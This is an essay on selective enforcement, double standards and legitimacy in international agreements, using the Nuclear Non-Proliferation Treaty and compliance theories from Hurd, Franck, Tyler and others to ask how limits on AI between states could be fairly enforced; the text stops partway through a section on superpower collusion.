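# Selective Enforcement, Double Standards and Legitimacy in International AI Agreements

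## What selective enforcement is, and the NPT as the standard example

Selective enforcement is the practice of applying a rule to some violators and not to comparable others. Critics usually accuse police and prosecutors of it within a country, and powerful states of it internationally, since those states draft many of the rules, fund much of the inspection and have the most say over penalties. They have long made this accusation about the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement that allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. The accusation matters for artificial intelligence because many proposals for international limits on AI take the nuclear regime as a model or a warning. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. The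 NPT example raises the question of whether any agreed limits on AI would bind the states that lead in it.

### Four points at which inequality can enter

Under an agreement of this kind, states write rules and inspectors check whether members follow them. A body then makes a finding of noncompliance, a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations, and that body, or often a different one, imposes a penalty.

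*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how several institutions share the monitoring and enforcement of nuclear agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections. Its Board of Governors has 35 member states, 13 with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected by the agency's full membership. The Board decides whether inspection results amount to noncompliance and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency has no power to punish states, and only the Council can order sanctions or military action. The Council's five permanent members, which hold vetoes, are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

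Unequal treatment can occur at any of these points. Suppose an AI treaty capped the computing power used to train any model. The rule itself could exempt certain states. Or the cap could bind everyone, but inspectors might visit data centres in only some countries. If inspectors went everywhere, the governing board might still condemn one state but not another in a similar case. Or the board might treat similar cases alike, but a veto could block the penalty for one state.

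*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) grades the nuclear regime on six criteria from political theory. It rates accountability "strong", because inspectors measure physical quantities and report to a board that can act on the results. It rates the capacity to correct violations "strained", because states with a veto can shield their allies and partners. The Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran came years after the violations it concerned. These are one analyst's grades, as Rost acknowledges, but they indicate that the regime's problems are mostly with penalties and much less with inspections.

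Critics of the nuclear regime often conflate two complaints. One is that the regime is two-tier, meaning that the text of the agreement gives different duties to different classes of state. Anyone can confirm this by reading it. The other complaint is selective enforcement, which occurs when enforcers unequally apply a rule that is equal on paper, at least within a class of states. This is much harder to prove, because a critic has to find two comparable violations and show that only one drew a penalty. The remedies also differ. Correcting an unequal text requires an amendment, which the favoured states can usually block, while enforcement can become more or less equal without any change to the text.

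### The treaty, article by article

The NPT contains both kinds of inequality, but the first is easier to see. The official text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven short articles.

Under Article I of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, every other member promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. The nuclear-weapon states thus give up sharing the bomb, while the other members give up having it. The final text of Article I also leaves one nuclear-weapon state free to help another build weapons. V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate to the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty, had noticed this gap in the draft and acknowledged that it might be an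 oversight, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967).

Article III concerns safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though they have made some voluntary arrangements with the agency. Article III also obliges every member to require safeguards when it sells nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

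Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all members to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination", as long as they respect Articles I and II. Members also agree to share equipment and knowledge, taking the needs of developing areas into account. Iran and the United States have argued for years over whether the right includes enriching uranium.

Article VI contains the main obligation on the nuclear-armed states, although it applies to every party. Each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article has no deadline or inspection system, and it names no body that could find a state in breach.

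Article IX(3) divides the treaty's members into two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after that date, so the list was already closed. China qualifies because it first tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. India, which tested in 1974, can never qualify. Because the definition depends on a date as well as a capability, a state that built a large nuclear arsenal today would still be a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

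Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have put its "supreme interests" in jeopardy. It must explain its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council, but the judgement is its own. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Amending the treaty is much harder than leaving it. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's Board. The same states must also ratify it before it takes effect for anyone. Trivedi called the draft version of this rule "a double veto".

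### The bargain and its extension in 1995

The usual account is that so many states signed such a treaty because it offered them a bargain. Non-nuclear-weapon states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and open their nuclear industries to inspectors. In return, they received a claim on civil nuclear technology under Article IV and a promise under Article VI that the nuclear-armed states would negotiate the elimination of their arsenals.

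Using the records of the Geneva committee, Hamidi (2019) found in *Law as discursive resource* that the American draft of August 1965 did not include the disarmament half of that bargain. Non-aligned delegations, those outside both Cold War blocs, pushed for a disarmament clause and got it. India also wanted a timetable for disarmament but did not get one.

Other negotiators saw the weakness. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, asked in February 1968 how states without nuclear weapons could accept an "interminable obligation" while the nuclear states carried on an "interminable nuclear escalation". *The NPT*, by the diplomat Sergio Duarte, sets her question beside an American pledge that the treaty's permanent viability would depend in large measure on the negotiations that Article VI calls for. The United States thus accepted at the time that nonproliferation and disarmament belonged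 together. In practice, however, the two are very different, since inspectors can check whether a state has diverted plutonium but there is no agreed way to check whether a state is negotiating in good faith.

For 25 years the non-nuclear states had one source of leverage, which was that the treaty was not permanent. Article X provided for a conference, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, to decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. That conference met in New York in April and May 1995. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) recounts that many developing countries feared a permanent treaty would let the nuclear-armed states keep their arsenals forever and avoid being held accountable. To address this, Indonesia and South Africa proposed tying the extension to a stronger review process and a list of disarmament goals.

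In the decisions adopted by the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995), the non-nuclear states won review conferences every five years, with preparatory meetings before each, and a programme of action. The programme called for a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests, early talks on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the armed states to reduce their weapons. The extension decision is one sentence, under which the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". Its preamble mentions the other decisions, but the extension does not lapse if the armed states fail to keep their commitments. The parties called the decisions a package, but legally the armed states received a permanent treaty at once, while the others received commitments for later and gave up the option of letting the treaty expire.

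The last part of the package concerned Israel. The Acronym Institute records that Arab states led by Egypt had made clear that their agreement depended on progress towards universal membership and progress on Israel's nuclear programme. The conference adopted a resolution calling on all states in the Middle East "without exception" to join the treaty and accept full safeguards. The resolution, a weaker version of an Arab draft, does not name Israel.

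Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT. All three have nuclear weapons, and because of the cut-off date they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean disarming first. Since they never accepted Article II, they cannot have violated it. Critics who say that the NPT punishes Iran and spares Israel are therefore not strictly describing unequal enforcement of the same obligation, because only Iran undertook it. They are describing a problem that may damage the treaty's standing just as much, which is that a state can do better by staying out than by joining and cheating.

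The conduct of nuclear suppliers is a clearer case of uneven application. In 1995 the NPT's parties agreed that new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states should require safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear material, a condition India and Pakistan had hoped to avoid. Kimball and Rydell write that many supplier states ignored this condition after the United States moved in 2005 to expand nuclear cooperation with India.

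### "Nuclear apartheid"

The best-known criticism of the treaty's structure predates the treaty and comes mainly from India, which was not an opponent at first. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes how Indian delegates initially sought one broad disarmament instrument covering tests, fissile material, stockpiles and delivery systems. By 1967 they faced a joint American and Soviet draft that covered almost none of this.

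Trivedi's speech of 28 September 1967 is probably the fullest early statement of the case. He began by recalling that British and French representatives had warned, before their countries' positions changed, that nuclear weapons would spread unless the existing nuclear powers stopped making them. Those powers did not stop, and new ones appeared in 1952, 1960 and 1964. On this view, a treaty that did not restrict production by the nuclear-armed states addressed only the consequence of that production.

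Trivedi also objected that the draft was unfair. The UN General Assembly had asked for a balance of obligations between armed and unarmed states, and Trivedi saw no balance between "a platitude" for the armed and "a prohibition" for the unarmed. Supporters of the draft said it had to be realistic about what the great powers would accept. Trivedi replied that it was just as unrealistic to expect threatened, unarmed states to welcome a discriminatory treaty. Members of alliances might feel protected by an ally's weapons, but non-aligned states near a hostile arsenal had no such protection. For them, the draft amounted to a "tacit licence" for armed states to go on arming.

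The phrase "nuclear apartheid" comes from the same negotiations. Hamidi traces it to an earlier speech, in which Trivedi said that countries with only civil nuclear programmes could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid" but would not accept "an atomic apartheid" that held back their economies. This complaint was narrower than the slogan later suggested, since Trivedi was objecting here only to inequality in peaceful technology. The word "apartheid" suited its audience because opposition to racial rule in South Africa and support for disarmament were two of the causes that united the non-aligned countries.

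By 1998 the emphasis had moved to the weapons. India carried out five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended them in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. His essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), centres on an argument about consistency. Singh asked why possession by India is dangerous if possession by five states makes the world safer, and why deterrence would not work in South Asia if it works for the West. He held that the 1995 extension of the NPT had settled the matter for India by permanently legitimising the existing arsenals. He also argued that most of the world already lived under nuclear protection, with Africa and southern Asia left outside.

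Singh also complained about enforcement. In Singh's account, China, a party to the NPT, had supplied nuclear technology to Pakistan in flagrant violation of the treaty, and the United States had continued to certify China's good behaviour. Singh wrote that nuclear powers that helped others to proliferate were "subject to no penalty". This is a charge of selective enforcement in the proper sense, because it concerns an alleged breach of a duty that China had accepted under Article I, and it would stand even if Article IX(3) did not exist.

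India had selfish reasons for describing the treaty as unequal, but that does not make the description wrong. Singh was justifying a decision that the Indian government had already taken, and his essay ends up asking for admission, with one section headed "Join the club". Hamidi argues that the language of apartheid has served mainly as a claim to status, and points out that India later sought American recognition as a nuclear-weapon state and settled for being a "responsible" one. An article in the South Asian magazine Himal dismissed the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and argued that India had been more secure before the tests than a decade earlier. In a 2016 Brookings book chapter, however, Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States, traced the tests to "long-festering differences" over the rules.

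### Consent and the restraint of neighbours

Defenders of the treaty answer that nobody forced the unequal terms on the non-nuclear states. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it, and 21 states abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France, according to the IAEA. Membership later became almost universal. Hamidi traces the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states to resolutions that Ireland proposed from 1958, so the superpowers did not invent it alone. In Geneva, Brazil and Sweden liked to call themselves "non-nuclear powers", and Poland's delegate denied that non-nuclear status was discriminatory.

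The other half of the reply is that these states gained something. Most governments mainly fear a neighbour getting the bomb, and a state that gives up its own nuclear option under inspection gets the same assurance about its neighbours. In the mid-1960s American intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had incentives to go nuclear; the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* counts only five that did so after the treaty was signed. Thomas Graham, who led the American effort at the 1995 conference, wrote with Douglas Shaw that the belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security helped to win the treaty's indefinite extension, though theirs is an account from the winning side (Graham and Shaw 1998).

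The reply is good but limited. The treaty did not necessarily cause the drop from 15 to five, because alliances and cost also held states back, and states with no wish for a bomb lose little by renouncing it. Consent is a firmer argument, but it also has limits. Governments that signed in 1968 agreed to a treaty with a disarmament promise and a date for reconsidering the treaty, and several of them doubt that the promise has been kept. More importantly, a state that accepts an unequal text has not thereby accepted unequal enforcement of it. Its consent can justify Article IX(3), but not a decision to overlook a breach because the violator has a powerful ally.

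### How far the comparison holds for AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think the comparison is misleading. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they make three objections about the technology, each of which also bears on double standards.

The first difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI is useful nearly everywhere, most of all in commerce. Nuclear fission has one overwhelming strategic use, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. This difference probably makes unequal rules harder to accept for AI. A non-nuclear state gave up a weapon that most governments had no plans to build, whereas a state on the lower tier of an AI agreement might be giving up part of its future economy. It would give up far less if the rule covered only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a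 given time.

Their next objection concerns excludability, the extent to which one party can keep a resource from another. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, and Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel for such materials. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. A few firms dominate its production, notably TSMC in Taiwan and its Dutch supplier ASML, but smugglers have moved many chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually. Better algorithms can also make up for missing hardware. Several works in Hatz's review, however, argue that chips are tangible enough, and their makers few enough, to give governments substantial control, although a leaked model, unlike uranium, can spread by copying. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, the leading states would have less power to impose an unequal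 deal than the nuclear powers had, and would depend more on others finding it fair.

The remaining objection is that nuclear weapons are close to an all-or-nothing matter, while the value of AI rises by degrees. Those who raise it concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence might change this. Article IX(3) could classify states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device by a certain date. An AI treaty has no such event to use. It might rely on a compute threshold, a limit set by the number of computing operations used to train a model, but any number would be an arbitrary point on a continuous scale and would need revising as methods improved. Whoever revised it could favour one state over another without writing that into the treaty.

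IAEA inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Rost points out that tests of an AI model can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. Findings of noncompliance with an AI agreement would therefore rest more on judgement, which would make it easier for a board to be lenient with one state and strict with another.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set common standards for technologies already in wide use. Their objections apply mainly to copying the machinery of non-proliferation, and do not show that the politics of an AI agreement would be different. In 1946, before the NPT, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan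 because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals would see an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead in much the same way. On their account, the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They think a similar basis for an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would mean.

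## Theories of why even-handed enforcement wins compliance

Whether double standards weaken an agreement depends on why states comply. A state that complies purely out of fear and expects punishment has little reason to care that another state escaped it. That escape could matter a good deal to a state that complies partly because it believes the rule deserves obedience.

### Three reasons for obeying a rule

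The political scientist Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), distinguishes coercion, self-interest and legitimacy as reasons for complying with rules. A coerced state complies because it fears punishment by a stronger party, as when a government scraps a weapons programme to avoid air strikes. A self-interested state complies because it calculates that doing so serves it better than the alternatives, as when a government accepts inspectors because they will also visit its neighbour. Both weigh consequences, but the coerced state ends up worse off than it was before the threat, while the self-interested one takes the best course open to it. A state moved by legitimacy complies because it believes that the rule, or the body that made it, deserves obedience.

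Hurd argues for taking legitimacy seriously partly because of the resources needed to sustain compliance. Coercion requires heavy spending on surveillance, and compliance drops when nobody is watching. Each use of force also breeds resentment, which makes voluntary compliance less likely next time. Members who comply out of self-interest keep reassessing whether to stay and will leave as soon as a better option appears. Legitimacy takes a lot of resources to build but fewer to maintain, because members who have accepted a rule follow it out of habit and need a special reason to break it.

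Selective enforcement weakens the threat of enforcement against the protected state but not against other states. It also makes the agreement less attractive to self-interested members if the protected state's violations harm them. Even members that no violation has harmed can stop believing that the rule deserves obedience. Hurd treats this belief as a fact about the person or state that holds it, not as evidence that the rule is just. Perceived hypocrisy can therefore damage the belief whether or not the perception is accurate.

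Legitimacy is hard to prove as the motive for compliance in any given case. Hurd considers five kinds of evidence and finds none conclusive. A compliance rate of 98 percent would fit all three motives equally well. Leaders' own explanations are unreliable, since some want to look like good international citizens and others like hard-headed bargainers. The excuses governments offer when they break a rule are a little more informative, because they suggest that governments still feel somewhat bound by it, but the excuses may be insincere. Hurd replies to sceptics that these problems affect every motive, so they give no reason to assume coercion by default.

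### Franck's four properties

In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the international lawyer Thomas Franck restated a theory from his 1990 book about which rules states see as legitimate. He used the term "compliance pull" for the pressure to comply that a rule exerts because states see it as legitimate. In his theory, the strength of this pull depends on four properties of the rule, which he called determinacy, symbolic validation, coherence and adherence.

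Determinacy is clarity about what a rule requires. A 1958 convention let a coastal state's continental shelf extend to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever exploitation was possible, which in Franck's view set no rule at all. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea replaced this with limits based on distance and depth. A clear rule is harder to evade because some arguments for getting around it become laughable. When Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, American lawyers could have invoked a reservation that let Washington exclude any matter it considered "domestic". They chose weaker defences and lost. Franck infers that nobody wanted to argue in court that mining a foreign harbour was a domestic matter.

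Symbolic validation is the use of ritual, pedigree and emblems to show that a rule belongs to the accepted order. Lightly armed UN peacekeepers restrain much stronger forces partly because they wear blue helmets. Franck shows that a rule's age has a similar effect, using the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by Iranian militants in 1979. Iran pointed to the embassy's earlier help to the Shah's secret police, but neither the Security Council nor the International Court of Justice would consider this an excuse. An old and widely valued rule such as diplomatic immunity can evidently survive a plausible complaint about the conduct of the state invoking it.

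Selective enforcement most directly damages a rule's coherence. A rule is coherent when officials apply it the same way in similar cases and it fits the principles behind other rules. Franck borrows an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin about strict liability, under which manufacturers pay for accidents even when they were not at fault. Even if strict liability were wrong in principle, Dworkin would rather it cover both washing machines and cars, or neither, than accept a "checkerboard" result in which it covers only one. If states think the same way, many would prefer a strict rule for everyone, or no rule, to one that binds only states without allies.

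Franck allows exceptions that follow a general principle. GATT, the postwar trade agreement, barred members from favouring some trading partners over others, but later let rich countries give preferences to the poorest ones. That exception served the agreement's purpose of expanding trade for all, and poverty was already a common ground for different treatment in other rules. Forgiving the debts of countries whose names begin with A to M would meet neither condition. By this test, an AI agreement could impose lighter duties on states with little computing power and remain coherent. Overlooking a violation because the violator hosts a great power's military bases would fail the test, unless someone could state the principle behind it and apply it to other states.

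Adherence is a rule's connection to the deeper rules about how the community makes and applies law. One of these is the legal equality of states. An agreement with unequal terms that states freely accept is easier to reconcile with this principle than a penalty that depends on a state's alliances. Selective enforcement reduces determinacy only indirectly, when repeated exceptions leave governments unsure what the rule actually forbids.

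Franck's theory explains why unequal enforcement should hurt compliance, but not by how much. His evidence is mostly well-chosen legal episodes, and one could probably find others in which states ignored clear, old and consistent rules. Franck opens his chapter with a study of people in American communities, rather than states, to show that legitimacy changes conduct at all.

### Tyler and fair procedure

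For that study, the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents and interviewed many of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, how likely they thought punishment was, whether they considered the conduct wrong, and how far they felt bound to obey the police and courts. The second interviews let him compare people's earlier views with what they later reported doing. Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America* (2001) reports that personal morality had the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy, and that the perceived risk of punishment had the weakest. A review of research on drug use that Tyler cites similarly found that the perceived risk of being caught and punished explained about 5 percent of the variation in use.

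Tyler traces legitimacy largely to procedural fairness, or how fairly authorities make decisions. People look above all for a chance to be heard, neutral and consistent application of rules, respectful treatment, and signs that officials are honest and have considered their needs. In Chicago's traffic court, judges often dismissed the cases of drivers who turned up in person, reasoning that the trip was punishment enough. These drivers paid nothing and got no record, but Tyler found that they were still angry because they had wanted a hearing on the merits and thought the process was unfair.

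This does not show that better procedure causes better compliance, because people who already respect the law may judge the police more kindly. The criminologists Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed newer studies and still found too little evidence that reforming police conduct raises legitimacy and, through it, compliance. Posch's doctoral thesis, which used a Scottish police trial and several randomised experiments with British and American participants, does find causal support for the view that procedural justice plays a central role. The link between perceived fairness and obedience seems well established among citizens, but the effect of changing the procedures seems less certain.

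### From citizens to states

A state does not have feelings as a driver in traffic court does, and Hurd admits that it is contentious to treat states as if they could feel obliged to follow a rule. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler extend the theory from policing to politics. They use African survey data to model how trust in government and procedural justice create a sense of obligation, which then leads to compliance. Their subjects are still individuals, though, and a government's decision to break a treaty passes through ministries, parliaments and sometimes a single leader.

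The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, suggest how obligation could work inside a government without any collective feeling. Once a state ratifies a treaty, following it becomes the normal procedure for its officials, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to persuade the rest. Officials who helped draft the rules may also be embarrassed to see their government break them. Evidence of double standards would give those proposing a violation a better argument, and it might also spare a leader public criticism at home for breaking the treaty.

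Other differences weaken the analogy. Drivers rarely choose their traffic laws and cannot withdraw from them, while states consent to treaties and can often withdraw. The stakes in a speeding case are far lower than national survival, and a sense of obligation strong enough to stop someone from littering may not stop a government that fears invasion. Governments also have reasons to invent grievances, so a complaint about hypocrisy may be an excuse for a decision already made.

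With no world police force, voluntary compliance matters more between states than within them. Neutrality is also harder to achieve, because the enforcers are parties with allies and rivals. Rost thinks uneven enforcement has eroded the IAEA's perceived neutrality but still rates the agency's overall legitimacy as adequate. Tyler found that people from different social and ideological groups often disagree about fair outcomes but largely agree about what makes a procedure fair. If the same is true of governments, rivals could agree on how to judge violations of an AI limit while disagreeing about who should lead in AI.

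### A simple model of compliance

These motives fit into one inequality. Suppose a state complies when

gain from violating < p × q × S + L

where p is the chance of detection, q is the chance that a detected violation brings punishment, S is the size of the penalty, and L is the weight of felt obligation, in the same units as the gain. The product p × q × S is the expected penalty. Hurd describes the same calculation, without L, as the common logic of coercion and self-interest.

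Suppose a weak state and a great power's protected ally would each gain 16 by violating an agreement. Both face the same chance of detection (p = 0.5) and the same official penalty (S = 30), but different enforcement rates (q). The expected penalty is 13.5 for the weak state, with q = 0.9, and 3 for the ally, with q = 0.2.

| State | Expected penalty | L | Total | Result when the gain is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
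| Weak state, rule seen as fair | 13.5 | 4 | 17.5 | Complies |
| Weak state, rule seen as hypocritical | 13.5 | 1 | 14.5 | Violates |
| Protected ally, rule seen as fair | 3 | 4 | 7 | Violates |

The weak state switches from complying to violating although the threat against it is the same. Once L has fallen to 1, even certain punishment would raise the total only to 16, leaving the state indifferent. To deter it, enforcers would have to improve detection or raise the penalty to more than about 33. But the fall in L matters only for a state whose gain lies between 14.5 and 17.5. The weak state complies either way if its gain is 10 and violates either way if its gain is 25.

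In this model, even-handed enforcement secures compliance only if the rate of punishment is high enough. If enforcers punished both states at the ally's rate of 0.2, both would violate. Suppose enforcers can politically sustain an average rate of only 0.55. Applying it equally gives each state an expected penalty of 8.25, and with L at 4 both still violate. Concentrating enforcement on the weak state would at least secure that state's compliance, provided its sense of obligation survived. This is an argument for selectivity when enforcement is scarce, but it weakens the more hypocrisy reduces L.

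No one has measured L for a state, and the fall from 4 to 1 is an assumption. A weak state might also violate for a different reason. After seeing an ally go unpunished, it might decide that the enforcers are lax in general and lower its estimate of its own q from 0.9 to 0.7. Its total would then fall to 14.5 with L still at 4, and it would violate without feeling any less obliged to comply. Hurd would object to the formula itself, because a state that has truly accepted a rule sees its interests differently, so legitimacy changes the gain as well as adding a term on the other side. The model still helps separate the quantities that researchers need to estimate from the evidence.

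### When exemptions shrink the benefit

Unpunished violations can also cause an agreement to collapse even if its members don't care about fairness. Suppose ten states agree to limit some activity. Each member gives up 15 by complying and gains 2 from every other member that complies, and a state that quits loses those gains. If all ten comply, each gains 18 and comes out ahead by 3. If one protected state violates the limit, the other nine each gain 16 and still come out slightly ahead. If two do, the remaining eight each gain 14, which is less than they give up, so all eight have reason to quit.

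This kind of damage depends on how much the other members benefited from the exempted state's restraint, so exempting a leading AI power would do more harm than exempting a state with few chips. A convincing public justification might restore legitimacy but would not restore that benefit. Conversely, side payments could keep members in an agreement they still resented. The two kinds of damage often occur together. Singh's complaint that China had helped Pakistan without penalty was about both an unpunished breach and a better-armed neighbour.

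Some of the harm may come before a treaty exists. Chayes and Chayes point out that states consider whether others will comply when they negotiate, and that important parties may refuse strict rules if they doubt it. The agreement may be vaguer as a result. Countries that expected a powerful state to escape punishment for exceeding an AI limit might accept only a loose limit, and then comply with it almost perfectly.

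### Managing noncompliance or punishing it

All of this assumes that states violate agreements on purpose. Chayes and Chayes think this is less common, and attribute most violations to ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control. They assume that states generally comply, because recalculating every commitment takes a lot of effort, negotiations fit treaties to the parties' interests, and governments accept that treaties bind them. They acknowledge that statistics could not prove or disprove this assumption. A state that cannot pay for inspectors or control its own companies needs money and technical help, and a larger penalty will not make it more able to comply.

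The alternative they propose, now called the managerial approach, relies on consultation, assistance, better ways of settling disputes and more openness about what each party is doing. They object to sanctions partly because sanctions work mainly against economically vulnerable and politically weak countries, and because only major powers can impose them alone. In their view, this makes the legitimacy of sanctions as an enforcement tool "deeply suspect".

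Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and punishment rare, but deny that this shows punishment is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras that rehearse less don't make more mistakes, but fails to notice that those orchestras have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose treaties they expect to be able to keep. The important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

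The paper illustrates the point with a model of two states that would each set tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. A state that cheats gains immediately, and the other responds by abandoning the treaty for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Even permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of no more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the link between deeper cuts and stronger enforcement is plausible, and the paper finds some support for it in trade, where stronger enforcement accompanied deeper commitments.

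They also dispute the managerial account of why states cheat. Lack of money or skill does not explain why states built oversized ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, but Japan systematically concealed violations, Italy built a cruiser about 20 percent over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000.

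Simmons reviewed later research on treaty compliance and found that scholars were more interested in testing particular mechanisms than in defending such schools. The two accounts probably apply to different kinds of agreement. Most governments would give up little under a requirement to report AI accidents, and failures to report might well come from confusion or understaffing. The argument of Downs and colleagues is stronger for a binding cap on frontier training, because the leading states would have to give up something they badly want.

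They write that fairness must "take a back seat to the correct disincentive", meaning that a penalty need not match the harm done or copy the original offence, but the violator must lose at least as much from it as it gained by cheating. That condition applies to every state with a reason to cheat, including the ally with q = 0.2, so their reasoning supports even-handed enforcement without appealing to legitimacy. The condition is hardest to meet for states strong enough to block their own punishment, and some realists conclude that a workable agreement has to grant those states privileges openly.

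## The realist case that working regimes need great-power privilege

A great power can stay out of an agreement, or leave one, at little risk because other states have few ways to punish it. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, conclude that such a state will not join a regime that others can turn against it, and that a regime without such states has nobody strong enough to enforce its rules. If that is right, drafters who insist on equal treatment will get either no treaty or one that nobody enforces. Smaller states would then lose the protection against their neighbours that an unequal treaty could have given them.

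### The veto as the price of participation

The standard example is the veto that the UN Charter gives the five permanent members of the Security Council. Bisley (2012), in *Great Powers in the Changing International Order*, recounts how a group of delegates led by H. V. Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, tried and failed to limit its use at San Francisco in 1945. One senior American delegate ripped up a draft of the Charter to show that there would be no Charter without the veto. In Bisley's account, the US Senate would have rejected a charter without it, as it had rejected the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor.

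The UN's founders believed that the League had failed because it gave no special role to the powerful. Japan seemed to prove their point when it announced its withdrawal in 1933, after the League condemned its seizure of Manchuria. But the lesson is less clear than they thought, because the League's Covenant had already given the leading powers permanent seats on its Council, and most decisions needed unanimity. The League lacked members willing to fight for its rulings, and a veto does not make members willing to fight. Bisley observes that the Security Council has rarely worked as intended, and argues that the conditions in which great powers could manage international order disappeared more than a century ago.

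### Bull, Simpson and Krasner on privilege

Hedley Bull gave the idea its best-known theoretical form in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He thought great powers have special rights and duties that other states recognise. They contribute to order by managing their relations with one another, which means preserving the balance of power, avoiding crises and limiting wars. They also use their superiority over weaker states, for instance to keep order within spheres of influence. Bull thought they could do this only if enough other states accepted the role, so they had to avoid flagrant disorder and meet some demands for just change. An essay in E-International Relations objects that the theory adds little, because management among great powers looks the same as the balance of power, and management of lesser states looks like domination. This objection is persuasive when a great power claims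 its special rights without fulfilling its duties.

In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson uses the term "legalised hegemony" for arrangements in which the law itself grants great powers their privileges, as it did at Vienna in 1815 and San Francisco in 1945. The great powers treat one another roughly as equals, and smaller states recognise that great-power status carries constitutional rights and duties. The NPT's list of five nuclear-weapon states fits this description well, and because the privilege is written down, everyone can see how far it extends.

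Stephen Krasner's *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) argues that rulers profess rules such as non-intervention and break them when it suits their interests, yet the rules survive for centuries. This challenges the theories of Franck and Tyler because it implies that hypocrisy may be the normal condition of a lasting rule. However, rulers can keep professing a rule that does little to restrain their conduct, and a rule like that would be of little use for an AI limit that a single serious violation could defeat.

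### Collusion between the superpowers

Critics of the NPT accuse the great powers of exempting both themselves and their friends. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to explain why the superpowers might exempt themselves but not their friends. They combine two familiar views of the treaty, as a bargain that benefits most states and as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on other states.

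Most states in the model will give up nuclear weapons if they expect their neighbours to do the same, but a few want them regardless. If nobody stops those few, the others lose their reason for restraint. The superpowers can stop the few, but coercion takes substantial resources, so they can sustain it only while most states comply voluntarily.

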